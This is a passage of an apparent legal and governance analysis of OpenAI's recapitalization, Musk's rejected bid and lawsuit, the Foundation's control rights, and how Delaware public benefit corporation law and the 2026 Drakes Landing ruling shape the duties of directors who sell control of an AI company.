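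Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in October 2025 that the nonprofit's stake was far too small. He compared it with the nonprofit's old right to all profits above the caps and concluded that the recapitalization moved hundreds of billions of dollars from the charity to investors and employees.

Mowshowitz's argument depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Suppose the caps had let investors and employees take the first $1 trillion of profits. If profits came to $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rules, but a 26% share would bring it $260 billion. If profits reached $5 trillion, it would have received $4 trillion under the old rules, against $1.3 trillion from its shares. The nonprofit gets the same amount either way at about $1.35 trillion in profits, leaving aside the warrant and any later dilution. Mowshowitz is right if profits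 well beyond the caps are reasonably likely, as OpenAI's predictions about AGI imply.

Public Citizen objected to who would receive the money. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, wanted the main payment to go to new charities independent of OpenAI.

Chan Loui said in February that the bid "sets a floor" under the price, because OpenAI would have to explain any lower figure. The outcome is consistent with this claim but does not prove it. The nonprofit's reported share was at least 25% before the bid and about 26% afterwards, so growth in the company's value explains most of the increase in the stake's dollar value. The share did rise if the starting point is the $30 billion reported in January, which was 19% of the $157 billion valuation.

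The evidence that the bid affected the nonprofit's powers is better. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board*, four days after the refusal, that executives were considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which could help it fend off hostile bids. But the attorneys general were already reviewing the plan, and former employees soon urged them to keep the nonprofit in control, so nobody can separate Musk's influence from theirs.

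### The offer in court

In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court in Oakland, California, refused Musk's request to block the restructuring while his lawsuit continued, but she offered a trial (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Federal judge denies Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion*).

OpenAI countersued in April, calling the bid a sham meant to disrupt its business. It alleged that the price was a joking reference to 974 Praf, a character in a science fiction novel by Iain Banks. It claimed unfair competition under California law and tortious interference, which means wrongfully disrupting someone's business relationships. In August the judge let the counterclaims proceed, according to Swift (2025), in *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition*. *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI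 Suit, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2025) explained that a legal privilege protects statements made in the course of litigation, but the judge found Musk's publicity for the bid too far removed from the litigation to qualify. She did not decide whether the bid was a sham.

After the recapitalization, Toberoff accused the attorneys general of trying to "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" with a hasty deal and promised to keep fighting, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The case went to trial in spring 2026 on claims that OpenAI and its leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves.

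On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that he had missed a three-year time limit and the jury had not ruled on the merits. The verdict was only advisory, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted, but the judge agreed with it and dismissed both claims as untimely.

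Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to The Decoder (2026). An appeal over the time limit would not in itself raise the question of what the directors owed a rival bidder. Chan Loui had suggested in February 2025 that Musk could add a claim over the board's refusal, but the jury's verdict concerned only charitable trust and unjust enrichment. None of the reported rulings decided whether OpenAI's board had a duty to accept or even consider his offer.

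## Who can sell OpenAI now, and under what duty

When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that its nonprofit would keep control after all, it described the new plan as "not a sale". That is accurate under the reasoning in *QVC*, because the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controlled OpenAI's business before and after the recapitalization. The duties that come with a sale of control would matter if somebody tried to buy the company today.

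### What the Foundation controls

Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation holds Class N shares, which give its board the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, as well as the power to remove them. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company when the recapitalization closed, and employees and other investors held 47%. A bidder who bought all of those shares would own nearly three-quarters of OpenAI Group but could not appoint any directors. Not For Private Gain describes the Foundation's right to remove directors as non-exclusive, so the bidder might be able to remove some, but the Foundation would choose their replacements.

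A friendly deal also needs the Foundation's approval. OpenAI Group must get it in writing before agreeing to sell its material assets, taken as a whole, or enter a "Deemed Liquidation Event". Startups' charters normally use that phrase for a merger or sale in which the existing holders lose control. OpenAI Group also needs approval to issue more Class N shares, to change its stated mission or, with an exception for some acquisitions, to create other shares that vote on directors.

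The memorandum requires the Foundation to send California's attorney general written notice, with all the material facts, 21 days before it consents to a change of control. The Foundation must also pay the reasonable cost of any experts the state hires to review the deal, but the memorandum does not give the state a veto. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) mentions advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, but no power to block them. An attorney general who objected to a sale would probably have to go to court and rely on charity law.

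The Foundation's rights last only as long as it holds the Class N shares, and its board decides whether to give them up. In principle, the board could transfer control of OpenAI without selling any of the Foundation's ordinary shares, or sell all of them and keep control.

On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation's board must in effect approve the company's actions in that area, and it can halt the release of a model. Before OpenAI agreed to these terms, Not For Private Gain had objected that a PBC's directors would have no duty to put the charitable mission above investors' interests. The mission-only rule answers that objection for safety and security, but on other matters the directors must still balance the mission against stockholders' interests. Neither attorney general's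 document settles whether choosing a buyer for the company is a safety decision.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

The Foundation's approval is a weaker check if the people giving it have already voted for the deal as directors of OpenAI Group. In June 2026, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board, including Bret Taylor, who chairs both. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee and attends OpenAI Group's board meetings without a vote. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported that David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the custody bank BNY were joining both boards in July. In September, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2026) announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he was joining the Foundation's board and its safety committee. He wrote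 that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

If nobody has left, the Foundation now has eleven directors, and eight or nine of them also direct OpenAI Group. The number depends on a promise that came due in October 2026. Delaware's version calls for two directors who serve only the Foundation, and Kolter and Christiano could fill those places. California's stricter version requires someone other than Kolter who was a Foundation director in October 2025 to serve only on the Foundation's board, so Christiano does not qualify.

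OpenAI defends the overlap between the two boards by saying that it helps the mission and commercial success advance together and avoids "fragmented governance". The two organisations have the same stated mission, and most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent of management. Directors who sit on both boards must also take yearly training on their duties to each organisation, although OpenAI Group's compliance chief helps provide it.

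OpenAI's defence is reasonable for everyday decisions but less convincing for a sale. OpenAI Group's directors would weigh the stockholders' financial interests against the mission, and then mostly the same people would have to review that decision on the charity's behalf. Under *Oberly*, a Delaware court would look closely at how independent they were.

### What the PBC statute requires

Section 365(a) of Delaware's company statute requires a PBC's directors to balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public benefit. It does not rank the three.

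Under Section 365(b), directors who make such a decision satisfy their duties if they are "informed", have no personal interest in the outcome, and reach a decision that someone of "ordinary, sound judgment" could approve. Section 365(c) gives them further protection, as Glover and Korn (2026) explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors*. A company's certificate may excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. If directors have no conflict of interest, failing to balance the required interests counts as neither for this purpose, unless the certificate provides otherwise.

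Few people can sue over how the directors balance competing interests. Section 367, in the Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023), requires plaintiffs to be stockholders who own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. At the October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, 2% of OpenAI Group was worth $10 billion. If the company lists its shares, which Dina reports could happen as soon as 2027, the threshold would fall to $2 million.

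### A lender takeover tests the statute

On July 29, 2026, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook (2026) issued the first Delaware court ruling on how these provisions fit with Revlon. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, he dismissed a suit over a change of control at a student-loan company. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so the account that follows is largely theirs.

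MPower Financing, a Delaware PBC, lends to international students who want to study in the United States. Its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025, and its attempts to raise money from new investors had failed. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, already held nearly $109 million of its debt and 25.5% of its common stock. They first offered $15 million in new financing. On January 30, they raised the offer to $20 million and asked for the right to convert their debt into shares.

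The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in MPower's last financing round, in July 2021. Full conversion would give the funds nearly 85% of the company and cut everyone else's stake from 74.5% to about 15%.

The board approved the outline of the deal but did not commit to deal only with the funds. Tilden Park's two representatives abstained. The board then appointed a committee of three independent directors, who hired their own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian Capital. Gordian was to find the same amount of money with much less dilution. Interested investors had nine days, from March 6 to March 15, to examine MPower's records and submit terms. The plaintiffs complained that Gordian never approached obvious candidates such as the student lender Sallie Mae, and that it turned away a group of existing stockholders who offered $20 million.

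Stockholders with more than half the shares wrote to the board to object and demand a vote. MPower's chief executive and one of its lawyers had also recommended a vote, but the company never held one. On March 28 the committee approved the deal, by then a loan of about $28 million. The funds gained the right to appoint seven directors and to veto mergers, new borrowing and the hiring or firing of managers. Holders of nearly 30% of the stock sued the committee for breach of duty and the funds for aiding the breach.

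Both sides appeared to accept that Revlon would have applied to an ordinary company. Cook used the distinction between a standard of conduct and a standard of review to decide what changes for a PBC. He concluded that a PBC's directors have no duty to get the best price, because they cannot make price their only goal and also balance it against other interests.

He left open whether a court should still apply enhanced scrutiny. A change of control can tempt directors to favour themselves whatever form the company takes, so he thought a version he called "PBC enhanced scrutiny" might apply. The court might then ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness.

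Section 365(b) decided the case, so Cook did not need to choose a standard of review. The plaintiffs conceded that the committee was disinterested and that they could not show gross negligence. Cook left open whether "informed" requires more than the absence of gross negligence in a sale of control. Even if it does, the plaintiffs' challenge fell short because they had attacked only the search for better financing, which concerned the stockholders' money and neither of the other two interests. They did argue that the committee had done no balancing, but too late and without supporting facts. A deal fails the "sound judgment" test only if the company gets essentially nothing in return, and MPower got a loan it urgently needed.

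The claim against the funds also failed. Section 365(b) treats protected directors as having satisfied their duties, so there was no breach for the funds to have assisted.

Glover and Korn, of the law firm Gibson Dunn, call the Revlon part of the ruling a holding, while the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the court did not rely on it. Morrison Foerster's description seems more exact, because section 365(b) would apparently have protected the committee anyway. A later judge might therefore feel free to disagree with the Revlon part, but would struggle to reconcile a duty to maximise price with section 365(a). Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware whom Cook cites, read the statute the same way in 2014.

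Cook also cites a possible compromise by Frederick Alexander and colleagues, without adopting it. Under it, courts could examine whether directors made reasonable efforts to get the greatest total value from a sale, but defer to the directors on how to divide that value between stockholders and the public.

Glover and Korn cautioned in August 2026 that a higher court might review the decision. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (September 2026) mentions no appeal. The common remark in early 2025 that nobody had litigated these questions is now out of date. However, the ruling concerns a PBC's directors, and no court has decided what a charity's board owes when it sells control of an AI company.

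### Two offers for an AI company

Suppose an AI company receives two cash offers. One buyer will pay $600 billion but rejects the company's safety commitments. The other will pay $500 billion and sign a binding promise to keep them.

If this is an ordinary company whose board has decided to sell, and both offers are sure to close, the directors must take the $600 billion offer. They may choose the $500 billion offer only if it is worth more to stockholders. For example, if the company would be worth $400 billion after a failed deal, a certain $500 billion is worth more than a $600 billion bid with less than a 50% chance of closing. The safety commitments do not count in themselves, because stockholders who take cash have no further stake in the company.

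Since 2025, an amended section 144 of the company statute has also protected some boards of ordinary corporations that sell control. Greco and Guarnera (2026) write in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that it can cover a sale that disinterested directors approve in good faith and without gross negligence. It might protect directors who searched poorly for buyers, but it would be less likely to protect directors who knowingly gave up $100 billion for the public's sake, since stockholders could argue that this was bad faith.

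In a PBC with no controlling owner, the directors may accept the $500 billion offer over the $600 billion one. A stockholder with 2% would receive $10 billion instead of $12 billion and could sue, but after *Drakes Landing* a complaint about the missing $2 billion would not be enough. According to Morrison Foerster, some lawyers call PBC status a "sweet pill" because it lets directors refuse a higher bidder who will not support the mission. The directors may also accept the $600 billion, as long as they are disinterested and have informed themselves about what would be lost. Stockholders may have the final say, because a Delaware merger ordinarily needs their vote.

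At current shareholdings and leaving aside the warrant, the Foundation's 26% of OpenAI would bring it $156 billion from the higher offer and $130 billion from the lower one. Because the Foundation is a charity that controls the PBC, its directors would have to ask whether an extra $26 billion in grants could do more for the mission than binding safety commitments at a leading AI developer. It is hard to see how they could answer yes unless they had good reason to doubt the lower bidder's promises. They could also refuse both offers, as a controlling owner may. If they chose the higher offer, California's attorney general would have at least 21 days to examine the decision.

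The other stockholders would lose $74 billion if the Foundation insisted on the lower offer, and *Drakes Landing* might not protect the Foundation from their claims. Glover and Korn point out that section 365(b) covers directors' decisions, and that claims based on a controlling stockholder's own duties need separate analysis. The Foundation's legal risk would grow if the buyer paid it extra for its Class N shares.

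The rule on safety could take the decision further from Revlon, because if choosing between these buyers is a safety and security issue, OpenAI Group's directors are not allowed to consider the $100 billion at all. Stockholders could then use Cook's reasoning against the rule, arguing that if section 365(a) bars directors from considering only price, it also bars them from considering only the mission. The Foundation could reasonably answer that Revlon's price duty comes from judges, whereas the mission-only rule is in the company's certificate. The memorandum describes that rule as consistent with section 141(a), which covers a board's power to manage a company. No court has ruled on the argument.

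### Whether the mission or the directors gain more

*Drakes Landing* is better evidence that PBC status protects directors than that it protects a mission. Nobody had to show that the deal was good for MPower's students, and because the plaintiffs bore the burden, the committee won without proving that it had considered them. Dechert (2026), the law firm that represented Tilden Park, welcomed the greater certainty that courts would uphold disinterested directors' decisions.

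One passage of the opinion could make the mission harder to enforce. Cook wrote that plaintiffs who call directors uninformed must allege failures concerning the three interests they have to balance. Morrison Foerster observes that, under this reasoning, a director might defend himself by showing he had considered just one of them. A stockholder who complained that a board had studied the price carefully and ignored the public benefit might then lose. The passage assumes that enhanced scrutiny applies, and a court facing that complaint might well read the passage more narrowly.

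The freedom still helps directors who want to protect a mission. An ordinary company's board would have to sell to the higher bidder in the example even if every director thought the buyer was dangerous. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) calls PBC status "not a free pass" and advises boards to keep a clear record of the interests they considered. Plaintiffs can demand such records before they sue, but MPower's stockholders had not. Even so, a record shows only that directors considered the mission, and they may still decide against it.

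At OpenAI, the obligation to put the mission first comes mainly from the charity and from the safety rule in OpenAI Group's certificate. Its competitor Anthropic, also a Delaware PBC, relies on a Long-Term Benefit Trust instead of a controlling charity. Under the terms Anthropic announced in 2023, trustees with no financial stake in the company would gain the power to elect a majority of its directors, who could take the lower offer in the example. However, those terms entitled the trust only to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company, and they let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. A bidder with enough stockholder support could have used that provision to weaken the trust before a sale. At OpenAI, a change that singled out the Class N shares for worse treatment would need the Foundation's written approval.
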